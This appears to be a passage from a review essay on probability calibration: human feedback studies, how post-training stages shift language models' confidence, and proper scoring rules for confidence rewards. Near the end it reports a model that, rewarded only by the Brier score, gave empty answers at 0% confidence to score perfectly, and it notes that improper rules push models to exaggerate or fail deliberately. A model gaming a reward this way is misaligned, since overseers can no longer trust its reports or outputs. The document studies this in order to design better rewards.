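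In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), people made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Stone and Opel report that the forecasts were about football games and that calibration feedback improved calibration, mainly by reducing overconfidence, without affecting discrimination. Feedback about discrimination didn't improve anything. People who learn that their discrimination is poor still don't know which games to rate differently. One study, by Sharp and colleagues, did find that feedback improved discrimination and left calibration unchanged. Stone and Opel suspect that this improvement was an artefact. Feedback may have led people to use a larger number of different probabilities, which can raise the discrimination score even when judgment hasn't improved.

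Stone and Opel's own experiment compared calibration feedback with task information. They showed 84 students, none with much knowledge of art history, slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each came from the later of two periods. The students rated 100 slides before training and another 100 afterwards. In between, 29 students received a graph of their own calibration and a few minutes of advice, including advice to avoid extreme probabilities where appropriate. Another 30 attended a half-hour art history lecture and practised on 20 slides. The remaining 25 did an unrelated task. The table shows how each group's averages changed on the harder half of the slides.

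| | Calibration feedback | Art history lecture | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Overconfidence | 0.19 → 0.11 | 0.18 → 0.18 | 0.19 → 0.17 |
| Resolution | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Brier score | 0.29 → 0.26 | 0.29 → 0.23 | 0.29 → 0.27 |

Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence but didn't improve discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination but didn't reduce overconfidence. Both groups' Brier scores improved, for different reasons.

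### Better calibration or just lower confidence?

The students who received calibration feedback may simply have learned to be less confident. Their average confidence (accuracy plus overconfidence) fell from about 75% to 69% on the hard slides and from about 77% to 72% on the easy slides. On the easy slides, they went from only slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. They also largely stopped using 0% and 100%, and gave most slides a probability between 30% and 70%.

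*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) found stronger evidence of a general shift. The researchers tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course of three to four hours. The course included six practice tests, with feedback on outcomes and calibration. In the researchers' own tests, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger. They also gave a population range for each of 20 cities, aiming to be 90% sure that the range contained the true figure.

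Before the course, the analysts were overconfident when giving ranges, which were much too narrow, but underconfident about the true-or-false statements. Afterwards, their ranges were better calibrated, but they were even more underconfident about the statements. Because their underconfidence grew even though their accuracy on the statements fell from 80% to 76%, their stated confidence must have fallen by more than four percentage points. The analysts' changes on the two tasks were uncorrelated. If the course had taught a general skill of judging one's own accuracy, those who improved most on one task should have tended to improve on the other.

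The study had no untrained comparison group, so the course may not account for all of the change. Its content would explain the direction of the change, though, because it dealt far more with overconfidence than with underconfidence and told trainees to assume their answer was wrong and explain why. Kelly and Mandel point out that the course would have looked highly effective if they had used only the range task, and harmful if they had used only the true-or-false task.

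Feedback can also correct people who are too pessimistic. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) used a memory game in which players earned 10 points for each item they remembered unaided, or fewer points per item if they chose to use reminders. Someone who remembers 60% of items unaided, and all of them with reminders, should use reminders only if each item then earns more than 6 points. People usually choose reminders too often. In the first experiment, with 164 participants, one group predicted its performance on five practice trials and learned the actual result after each. This reduced underconfidence, and the group's later choices were closer to optimal. The second experiment, with 416 participants, replicated the finding and showed that making predictions without feedback was ineffective.

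In an earlier experiment by Engeler and Gilbert, nine practice trials improved people's predictions, but people still used too many reminders. This suggests that accurate self-knowledge doesn't automatically lead to better decisions. Ngai and Gilbert added a bonus for high scores and a more sensitive measure of people's choices, and either change might explain the difference in results.

### Learning more about the task

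On Stone and Opel's easy slides, the art history lecture increased overconfidence. Accuracy rose from 74% to 81%, but average confidence rose about twice as much, from roughly 78% to 92%. The students knew they had learned something and, without feedback on their calibration, overestimated how much. The lecture may have encouraged this by presenting the characteristics of each period as firm rules. Stone and Opel compare the result with a 1965 study by Oskamp, in which clinical psychologists and psychology students answered questions about a patient. As they received more information, their confidence rose but their accuracy barely improved.

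Better performance can also make calibration look better without any improvement in self-knowledge. Stone and Opel recount a 1977 experiment in which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people samples of European and American handwriting to study. They then answered 71% of the test questions correctly, compared with 51% for people without this training. They were also better calibrated, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff attributed this to the hard–easy effect, the tendency to be overconfident on questions people get right 50–70% of the time and underconfident on those they get right 80–100% of the time. Raising accuracy from about 50% to about 70% therefore brings it closer to people's usual level of confidence, just as higher accuracy lowers the ECE of a language model that always states high confidence.

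Practice can also raise accuracy and confidence together. *Metacognitive Confidence Increases with, but Does Not Determine, Visual Perceptual Learning* found this in a visual task, but found no significant change in how well people's confidence distinguished their correct judgments from their mistakes.

### Scoring people's confidence

*Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019) compared rewarding performance with rewarding accurate confidence. Over eight training sessions, 61 people made 2,160 judgments about which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 4. The software adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone near 75% correct. A control group of 32 earned points for the level of difficulty they reached. The other 29 earned points for the accuracy of their confidence ratings, measured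 as one minus the Brier score. The four ratings counted as probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In a final test without feedback, average scores had risen in the group that earned points for confidence and fallen in the control group. The improvement extended to a memory task that the training hadn't covered.

This is the closest human parallel to the difference between rewarding success and scoring confidence, but the control group didn't receive ordinary outcome feedback. Their points reflected difficulty, so the group couldn't tell from them how often they were right.

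The other group may also have improved because the rating scale changed meaning when training began, a change that Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Metacognitive Improvement*. Before training, the lowest rating, 1, meant only "very low confidence", which someone choosing between two images would naturally use for a pure guess, with a 50% chance of being right. During training, the scoring rule treated that rating as a 0% chance, so a guess rated 1 scored 0.50 on average, while the same guess rated 2 or 3 scored 0.72. People could score higher by raising their ratings without learning anything about their own accuracy. Average confidence did jump between the last five trials before training and the first five trials of training.

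Rouy and colleagues repeated the experiment with the four ratings running from 50% to 100% and rewards in every session. They compared 18 newly trained people with the original control group and found moderate evidence that training did not improve metacognitive efficiency, which is discrimination adjusted for task performance. The sample was small and the test concerned discrimination, so scoring might still improve calibration, but the original result is weak evidence that it does.

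Other studies of scoring also conflict. Ziemba, Goris and colleagues (2024) report that people got better at judging their own perception, especially when the judgments were difficult and feedback came after every trial. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, argues that a score for training people needs qualities besides being proper. Martin and Mandel tested a version of the logarithmic score meant to be easier to understand. One group saw this score after every answer and learned after each block whether it was over- or underconfident, but its calibration didn't improve.

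Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had more success in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. In an analysis that matched similar students, less than half an hour of the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration.

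### Experts who get quick results

Some professionals are well calibrated. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* cites evidence, including studies by Keren and by Murphy and Winkler, that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US National Weather Service forecasters show little or no overconfidence. All of them regularly get feedback on their judgments. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow soon finds out whether it rained, can't easily dispute the result, and makes a similar forecast the next day.

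These forecasters may have learned calibration partly from instruction, as well as from seeing how the weather turned out. Stone and Opel note that meteorology provides explicit calibration training, while most medical and clinical psychology programmes teach their subject matter with little guidance on turning it into probabilities. Forecasters also have to state a number, which makes their errors easy to count.

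Geopolitical forecasting tournaments, in which people give probabilities for political events, create similar conditions. Kelly and Mandel cite Mellers and colleagues (2014) and Moore and colleagues (2017) as evidence that calibration feedback can help in these tournaments. In the 2017 study, a training programme that included such feedback was associated with better calibration, mainly through less overconfidence. But tournament forecasters typically also get practice, instruction in probability and rewards for accuracy, so it is hard to say how much the feedback contributed.

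A lack of feedback doesn't always lead to overconfidence. Intelligence analysts rarely learn promptly how their assessments turned out, yet Kelly and Mandel describe an analysis of more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts that found underconfidence. This may be because vague or cautious forecasts protect analysts from blame. Incentives can raise or lower stated confidence, and without feedback people may not notice the error.

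### How overconfidence survives feedback

People often see results only for the options they chose, a problem that Einhorn and Hogarth analysed in 1978. Suppose a manager interviews 100 applicants and estimates that 20 of them each have an 80% chance of doing well and the other 80 each have a 20% chance. The manager hires the 20 and rejects the rest. Suppose also that the interviews are useless and every applicant really has an 80% chance. About 16 of the 20 new employees will do well, and the manager will seem to be an excellent judge of people. About 64 of the 80 rejected applicants would have done well too, but the manager never finds this out.

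In this example, selective feedback can preserve the manager's overconfidence about picking good applicants. When people choose which tasks to attempt, it can instead leave them too pessimistic about the tasks they avoid. Someone who overestimates their chances tries the task, fails and can learn from it, but someone who underestimates them never discovers the mistake because they decline the task.

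People can also misremember or misinterpret their results. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied managers who kept overestimating their future performance despite repeated feedback, and found that they remembered their past results as better than they were. Kelly and Mandel mention that outcomes can also increase overconfidence through hindsight bias, in which people who know a result believe they could have predicted it. People also give more weight to evidence that agrees with a choice they have already made, and Maechler, Donner and Stocker (2024) found that feedback only partly corrects this.

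### How far the comparison with AI training goes

A training run avoids several of these problems. It normally assigns the tasks, so an agent can't avoid the ones it expects to fail, and the software records every outcome accurately. But GRPO still gets no learning signal from groups in which every attempt fails.

People and models differ mainly in how they use their results. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees looked at a graph, saw that their numbers were too high and wrote lower ones. They did most of their learning after only 200 answers and a short conversation, while a training run produces far more outcomes. Outcome-only training never shows the model its record, and the reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. If Haddara and Rahnev are right that feedback helps people by letting them change strategy, then this kind of training largely lacks the process that improves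 human calibration and is left with reinforcement, which did little in their experiments. Listing an agent's past results in its prompt would be closer to what the human trainees received.

Outcome-only training is more like Stone and Opel's lecture in one respect, because it can make an agent much better at a task without giving it any information about whether its confidence is too high. The students' confidence rose more than their accuracy because they made a reasonable guess about how much they had learned. A model may not do the same, but the experiment shows that becoming more capable doesn't by itself correct overconfidence.

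Developers can also make the reward depend on the stated probability, as *Rewarding Doubt* does with a logarithmic scoring rule. The human studies suggest checking what a model learns from this by testing it on tasks of varying difficulty. Kelly and Mandel could tell that their analysts had become less confident in general only because the analysts were already underconfident on one of the two tests. A model that has learned only to state lower probabilities would look well calibrated on tasks as hard as those in its training, but underconfident on easier ones.

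## How post-training has changed models' confidence

A pretrained model's token probabilities are often close to its accuracy, but most kinds of post-training push them too high. The results for stated confidence are more mixed, because models that reason at length sometimes state their confidence more accurately than models that don't.

### Calibration before post-training

Pretraining scores a model's probabilities directly. If the model gives probability $p$ to the token that actually comes next, its loss is $-\log p$, which is a proper scoring rule. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise. A model that gives "yes" a probability of $p$ has an average loss of $-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. Pretraining therefore favours probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs in the training text.

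In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether these probabilities also match how often the model is right. They gave multiple-choice questions to pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and recorded the probability of each option's letter. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. Calibration also depended heavily on the question format. Without a list of options, a model has to split its probability between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

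Kadavath and colleagues also showed models their own answers and measured the probability they gave to each answer being true. These probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt included solved examples, and less so without them. The researchers then trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. The models learned to do this well on the kinds of question they had trained on. After training only on trivia, they could partly separate the arithmetic and code problems they would solve from those they wouldn't, but their probabilities on these problems were poorly calibrated. This training scored predictions against outcomes, so it doesn't show what models would learn from a reward for success alone.

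*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the finding to questions without listed options by grouping answers that have the same meaning. Pretrained models were calibrated in this sense when they answered without reasoning first, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well. The paper's theory predicts calibration where a model could easily learn to tell from the question how its answers will be distributed, which is harder when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning.

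Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs using a model of human preferences. These models seemed miscalibrated, but dividing their internal scores by 2.5 before converting them into probabilities largely fixed the problem on several tests. This adjustment, known as raising the temperature, flattens each distribution without reordering the options. RLHF had made the probabilities too extreme, but they still contained information about which answers were likely to be correct.

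OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 plotted accuracy against confidence before and after post-training, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. The pretrained model was almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.007, which rose to 0.074 after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite this report as an exception to the general lack of published calibration figures.

### Confidence after each stage

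*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five pretrained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities and counted the wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence. Each pretrained model gave between 38 and 104 such answers, while each post-trained model gave between 560 and 2,061. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B, expected calibration error rose from about 0.02 to 0.26.

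Part of the increase came from the chat format. When Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same bare prompts as the pretrained ones, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral 7B, from 924 to 378 in Qwen3 8B and from 637 to 108 in Llama 3 8B. The pretrained versions had made 63, 92 and 18 confident errors, so the bare prompts removed about half of Mistral's increase, two thirds of Qwen's and 85% of Llama's. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the models' parameters account for most of the effect, which these counts don't support for Qwen or Llama. With bare prompts, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the pretrained ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense mention that the format also makes post-trained models more confident in an answer that appears as their own output than in the same answer from a user.

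The most detailed evidence comes from Tülu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released a version after each training stage. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other, without a separate reward model. The third was RLVR. The table shows the share of all questions that each version answered with at least 95% confidence, and how often those answers were wrong.

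| | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Errors among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8.0% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| After RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13.5% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors became almost 14 times as common, but confident answers overall became about four times as common, and most of the additional ones were right. The error rate among confident answers, which is a better measure of how much less reliable high confidence became, roughly tripled. The exact error rate is less meaningful because confidence was measured as an average per token, so a three-token answer with an average of 95% can have a total probability as low as 86%.

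DPO caused nearly half of the rise in confident errors, and RLVR caused a little under a third. Preference training also seems to have hurt calibration in another family of models, built on Mistral 7B. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the pretrained and SFT versions were better calibrated. Huang and colleagues' per-token measure is harder to interpret for a similar Mistral family because the SFT version answered in full sentences. Ordinary words such as "the" and "official" lowered its average, so it appeared to make fewer confident errors than the pretrained model, even though its distribution over the first token of the answer had become much more concentrated.

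### Reward models that prefer confident answers

An outcome-only reward ignores stated confidence, but an RLHF reward model takes the whole response as input, including any statement about its own reliability. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how stated confidence affects the reward. The researchers added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to the end of each response in almost 3,000 pairs, each with one response better than the other.

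A reward model called ArmoRM preferred the better response in 92% of pairs when the responses had no confidence scores. When the better response had a score of 0 to 3 and the worse one had 7 to 10, it preferred the worse response 59% of the time. Leng and colleagues also compared copies of the same response that differed only in the score. ArmoRM preferred the more confident copy 97% of the time for good responses and 87% for bad ones. A model trained with DPO, which can also serve as a reward model, had a weaker bias and preferred the more confident copy about 60% of the time in both cases.

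Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with PPO and an uncorrected reward model, and asked for a confidence score in some of the training prompts. On an object-counting test, the trained model's accuracy and ECE added up to 1 and its AUROC was 0.5, the same as for a model that always gives its confidence as 10 out of 10. Mistral 7B changed much less under the same training.

Neither of the two proposed corrections requires the right answers. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model to prefer a high confidence score on the better of two responses and a low one on the worse. The training data includes each response with both a high and a low score.

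The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward. It removes the confidence score from the response, obtains a reward $\hat r$ for what remains, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the final reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

If a response scores one point above the average, full confidence adds a point and zero confidence subtracts one. If it scores one point below, the signs reverse. This penalises misplaced confidence, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. The adjustment is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so a model maximises its expected reward by stating full confidence when its expected score is above the average and zero confidence otherwise. The average also reflects the reward model's judgement of general quality rather than the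 chance of being correct.

Both corrections usually reduced ECE without much loss of accuracy. When Llama 3 8B answered CommonsenseQA's multiple-choice questions directly, its ECE was 0.17 after ordinary PPO, 0.12 after PPO-M and 0.05 after PPO-C. Its AUROC stayed between 0.56 and 0.58, barely better than guessing. The improvement came mainly from lower confidence overall, as in many of the experiments that gave people calibration feedback.

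The effect of ordinary PPO is less clear. In Leng and colleagues' results, expected calibration error was lower after PPO than after SFT in 13 of 24 comparisons, although they describe PPO as making calibration worse. Accuracy also rose in many of those 13. Their evidence that reward models favour confident wording is much stronger than their evidence that ordinary PPO increases calibration error.

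### Different training methods on the same data

Released models differ in many ways besides the training method. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026, *Know When You're Wrong*) controlled for this by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with SFT, GRPO and DPO. Four of their seven tasks asked the model to choose a label, and its confidence was the probability of the label it chose. On the other three, the model wrote an answer, and a second prompt asked whether the answer was correct. Its confidence was the probability of "Yes" rather than "No". The training data included these yes-or-no questions.

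SFT, GRPO and DPO all raised average accuracy, from 78% to between 81% and 82%. SFT also reduced ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88. GRPO and DPO reduced ECE only to 0.135 and 0.117, and their AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.79. On a set of trivia questions, SFT reduced ECE from 0.255 to 0.050 even though accuracy fell slightly, so higher accuracy can't explain the better calibration there.

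The difference follows from what each method optimises. In the earlier example, "yes" was the right answer 70% of the time, and the SFT loss, which is the same as the pretraining loss, was lowest when the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.7. If the model instead earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

This is highest at $p = 1$. Trained on the same set of answers, a model learns to be 70% confident under SFT and to say "yes" every time under reinforcement learning. Both policies are sensible for their objectives, but only the SFT model's probability is a meaningful measure of confidence.

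GRPO's effect on AUROC differed by type of task. On the three tasks where the model judged its own answers, AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.85, while on the four classification tasks it fell slightly. The model had trained on questions about whether its answers were right, and it got better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But its confidence still jumped between values near 0 and near 1. Xie and colleagues noticed that on trivia questions, GRPO and DPO moved this jump close to the point where accuracy was 50%. As noted earlier, a reward for accepting and declining tasks at equal stakes should produce the same 50% threshold.

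These results are limited evidence about SFT in general. For the yes-or-no questions, SFT amounts to scoring the model's predictions against outcomes with a logarithmic rule. Tülu 3's SFT stage instead trained the model to imitate responses to a broad range of prompts, and it doubled the error rate among confident answers. The experiment also started from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so it measured the effect of adding more. Other post-trained models started from very different levels of calibration. On three of the four classification tasks, GLM-4 9B had an ECE below 0.04, while Gemma 3 12B had slightly lower accuracy and an ECE between 0.13 and 0.20.

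Xie and colleagues also show why a spread of probabilities is useful. They let the model look up a source whenever its confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions the original model looked up only from 25% to 31%, because few of its confidences were between those thresholds. For the SFT version, the share rose from 2% to 84%, so a developer could use the threshold to control how often the model looked up a source.

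### What token confidence measures after reasoning

Amazon's study *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* also found much better calibration after SFT than after GRPO, but the token probabilities in the two cases measured different things. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 500 examples each of multiple-choice questions and content moderation. The 8-billion-parameter model's ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.17 before training, 0.15 after GRPO and 0.06 after SFT. GRPO raised accuracy more. The pattern was similar on two datasets not used in training.

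However, the SFT models answered immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first. Once a model has written "so the answer must be B", the token probability of B as its answer is close to 1, whether or not B is right. Yaldiz and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different option. The model switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases and gave it a probability near 1. The token probability therefore measured how clearly the reasoning pointed to an option.

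The models were already giving very high probabilities to their decisions before GRPO training began. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question, at least 94% of the final decisions had a probability above 99%. They argue that RLVR couldn't improve calibration because there were no calibrated responses to reinforce. More varied probabilities wouldn't have solved the problem, though, because the reward depended only on whether the decision was correct. When they added a loss that pushed the probabilities towards uniform after wrong decisions, ECE fell by up to 9 percentage points compared with GRPO alone.

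Token confidence can still be informative if it covers the whole chain of reasoning. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems with SFT, GRPO and on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, a stronger model provides a target for each token of the trained model's own attempts. They measured how concentrated each model's next-token predictions were, and tested whether this confidence was useful at three points.

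Before it began reasoning, the GRPO model tended to be more confident on the problems it went on to fail. Its confidence predicted which problems it would solve with an average AUROC of 0.32, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.59 for the starting model and 0.64 after distillation. On MATH500, the largest of the four test sets, the AUROC was 0.26. Reversing the ranking there would have given 0.74, so the confidence scores did contain information about difficulty. The scores measured only how predictable the model's first token was, and there is no reason to expect that to match its chance of success.

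The SFT model's confidence during reasoning was the best guide to which attempts to abandon early, but the GRPO model's confidence was the most useful after reasoning. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took a majority vote, either over all of them or over the 10% with the highest average confidence. Voting over only the most confident 10% raised the GRPO model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the SFT model's from 59.8% to 54.4% and the distilled model's from 58.5% to 53.5%.

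These tests measure discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, so they don't conflict with the evidence that reinforcement learning leaves token probabilities too high. A developer could use the GRPO model's confidence to choose among finished solutions even if it doesn't match their actual chance of success.

### Reasoning models and stated confidence

The best evidence that reasoning models have improved concerns the confidence they write out. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models, all with about 32 billion parameters, with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The prompt asked each model to solve the problem, assess its confidence and choose one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models did better on all three measures (ECE, Brier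 score and AUROC) in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

Higher accuracy doesn't explain this result. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 percentage points less accurate than GLM-4, but its ECE was 0.04 lower and its AUROC 0.08 higher. In another pair, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct put more than 80% of its trivia answers in the two highest confidence ranges, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used a wider variety of ranges and was close to perfectly calibrated when its stated confidence was above 60%.

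Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to the reasoning, in which models consider alternatives, check their answers and revise earlier steps. When they edited R1-Distill's reasoning to leave only the steps that led directly to its answer, ECE on trivia questions rose from 0.04 to 0.16, about what it was without any reasoning. Removing the model's explicit assessment of its confidence made little difference. The reasoning seems to help by leaving a record of doubts and rejected alternatives, which the model can use when it states its confidence.

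Models can get some of the same benefit without further training. When Yoon and colleagues put three examples of this kind of reasoning in GLM-4's prompt, its ECE on trivia questions fell from 0.15 to 0.03 and its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80. The improvement therefore doesn't require reinforcement learning, and R1-Distill itself learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. But outcome rewards did help produce DeepSeek-R1's style of reasoning, which then gave other models better evidence about their answers. This fits the idea that any gain in self-knowledge from outcome-only training is a by-product of learning to check one's work.

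Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that models trained to reason left far fewer hard factual questions unanswered but were worse calibrated. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained to reason, left only 76. Accuracy stayed at about 17% on the questions that all models of this size attempted, and ECE rose from 0.59 to 0.64. A pair of 14-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern.

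The change in these models came with imitation training, although the paper's title attributes it to RLVR. The corresponding models trained with reinforcement learning left 63 and 103 questions unanswered, almost the same as the imitation-trained models, and had slightly lower ECEs. Reinforcement learning may still be the original cause, because the imitated reasoning came from a model trained with it. DeepSeek-R1 left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for DeepSeek-V3, but its accuracy and ECE were both better.

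Yoon and colleagues and Tu and colleagues thus reach opposite conclusions about the same two models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Yoon and colleagues' factual questions had accuracies of about 50% to 75%, and R1-Distill rarely stated a confidence below 55%. A model that stays above 55% can be well calibrated when it gets 73% of questions right, but will be very overconfident when it gets 17% right. Tu and colleagues also excluded the questions that the more cautious model declined to answer, so their ECE doesn't count declining as an expression of low confidence.

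### How much of the change is just higher accuracy?

The sum of accuracy and ECE, used earlier to estimate average confidence, helps separate changes in confidence from changes in performance. The sum equals average confidence if a model is overconfident at every confidence level, and is otherwise an upper limit on it. Each arrow in the table runs from the model before the training in question, or a counterpart that did not receive that training, to the model that did.

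| Comparison | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Sum | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leng and colleagues: Llama 3 8B, PPO, school mathematics | Stated | 55% → 74% | 0.44 → 0.26 | 98% → 100% | 0.51 → 0.52 |
| Xie and colleagues: Qwen3 4B, GRPO, four classification tasks | Token | 82% → 86% | 0.16 → 0.14 | 98% → 99% | 0.79 → 0.78 |
| Yaldiz and colleagues: Qwen3 8B, GRPO, CommonsenseQA | Token | 81% → 84% | 0.17 → 0.15 | 97% → 99% | Not given |
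| Tu and colleagues: DeepSeek-V3 and R1, hard factual questions | Stated | 28% → 35% | 0.50 → 0.32 | 77% → 66% | Not given |
| Tu and colleagues: Qwen2.5 32B and R1-Distill, hard factual questions | Stated | 17% → 18% | 0.59 → 0.64 | 77% → 82% | Not given |
| Yoon and colleagues: Qwen2.5 32B and R1-Distill, trivia | Stated | 72% → 73% | 0.13 → 0.04 | 85% → 77% | 0.77 → 0.78 |

In the first three rows, ECE fell only because accuracy rose towards confidence that was already near 100%. The ordinary reinforcement learning run of Damani and colleagues, described earlier, showed the same pattern. Calibration error grows when accuracy rises less than confidence. In Ma and colleagues' GRPO run on Qwen3-8B, for example, their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.31 to 0.36. So studies can report better or worse calibration after reinforcement learning even if the models' confidence behaved in much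 the same way.

In the fourth and last rows, by contrast, confidence appears to have fallen while accuracy rose or held steady. Both rows compare a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one, and the models stated their confidence in words or numbers. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of an outcome reward, because DeepSeek-R1's training included imitation as well as reinforcement learning, and R1-Distill's included only imitation.

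Having a model write out its confidence doesn't guarantee an improvement either. After GRPO, Fan and colleagues' model kept stating the same few confidence values whether its answers to coding problems were correct or incorrect. Yoon and colleagues' prompts asked models to assess their confidence before choosing a range, while many other studies ask for a number after the answer.

Most of these comparisons involve open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and few developers publish comparable figures for the most capable models. Yoon and colleagues tested several sizes and found that the advantage of reasoning models over their non-reasoning counterparts grew with size. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 also improved on its non-reasoning counterpart. Larger reasoning models may therefore state their confidence in an answer more accurately than the small models used in most controlled experiments.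 However, DeepSeek-R1's ECE was still large, at 0.32 on hard factual questions.

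## Rewarding stated confidence with a proper scoring rule

A reward based only on outcomes doesn't reward accurate confidence, but developers can add a term that does. After answering, the model writes the probability that its answer is correct. A program then checks the answer, and the reward depends on both the stated probability and the result of the check. Some formulas that look reasonable train a model to exaggerate its confidence, and others train it to fail on purpose.

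### Why honesty minimises the Brier penalty

Let $p$ be the true probability that an answer is right and $q$ the probability that the model states. As in the earlier breakdown of the Brier score, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on $q$, and the first is zero only when $q = p$. An honest statement therefore has the lowest expected penalty, and any other statement adds the square of its error. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 90% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

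Without the squaring, the penalty would be the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, and its expected value would be $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected penalty would be 0.42 when it states 70% but only 0.30 when it states 100%. A model trained this way would learn to round every probability above 50% up to 100% and every probability below 50% down to zero.

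A scoring rule is strictly proper if a speaker can get the best expected score only by stating the true probability $p$ that the answer is right. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) traces the theory from work by McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971 to a general treatment by Gneiting and Raftery in 2007. A central result is that every strictly proper rule corresponds to a strictly convex curve, which gives an honest speaker's expected score at each value of $p$. Because the curve bends upwards, an honest speaker who learns more about whether the answer is right scores better on average.

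### Rewarding correct answers as well

The Brier score can't be the whole reward if the model also chooses the answer. A model that states its true probability of being right, $p$, loses $p(1-p)$ on average, which is zero whether the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it further with the Brier score as its only reward. It gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy fell to 0% while its Brier score and ECE were perfect.

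Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a reward for correctness. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward and its expected value are

$$R = y - (q-y)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Whatever answer the model gives, its average reward is highest when it states $q = p$, and that reward is then $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its actual chance of being right. The average reward is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance, 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, and zero for one with no chance that is stated with 0% confidence.

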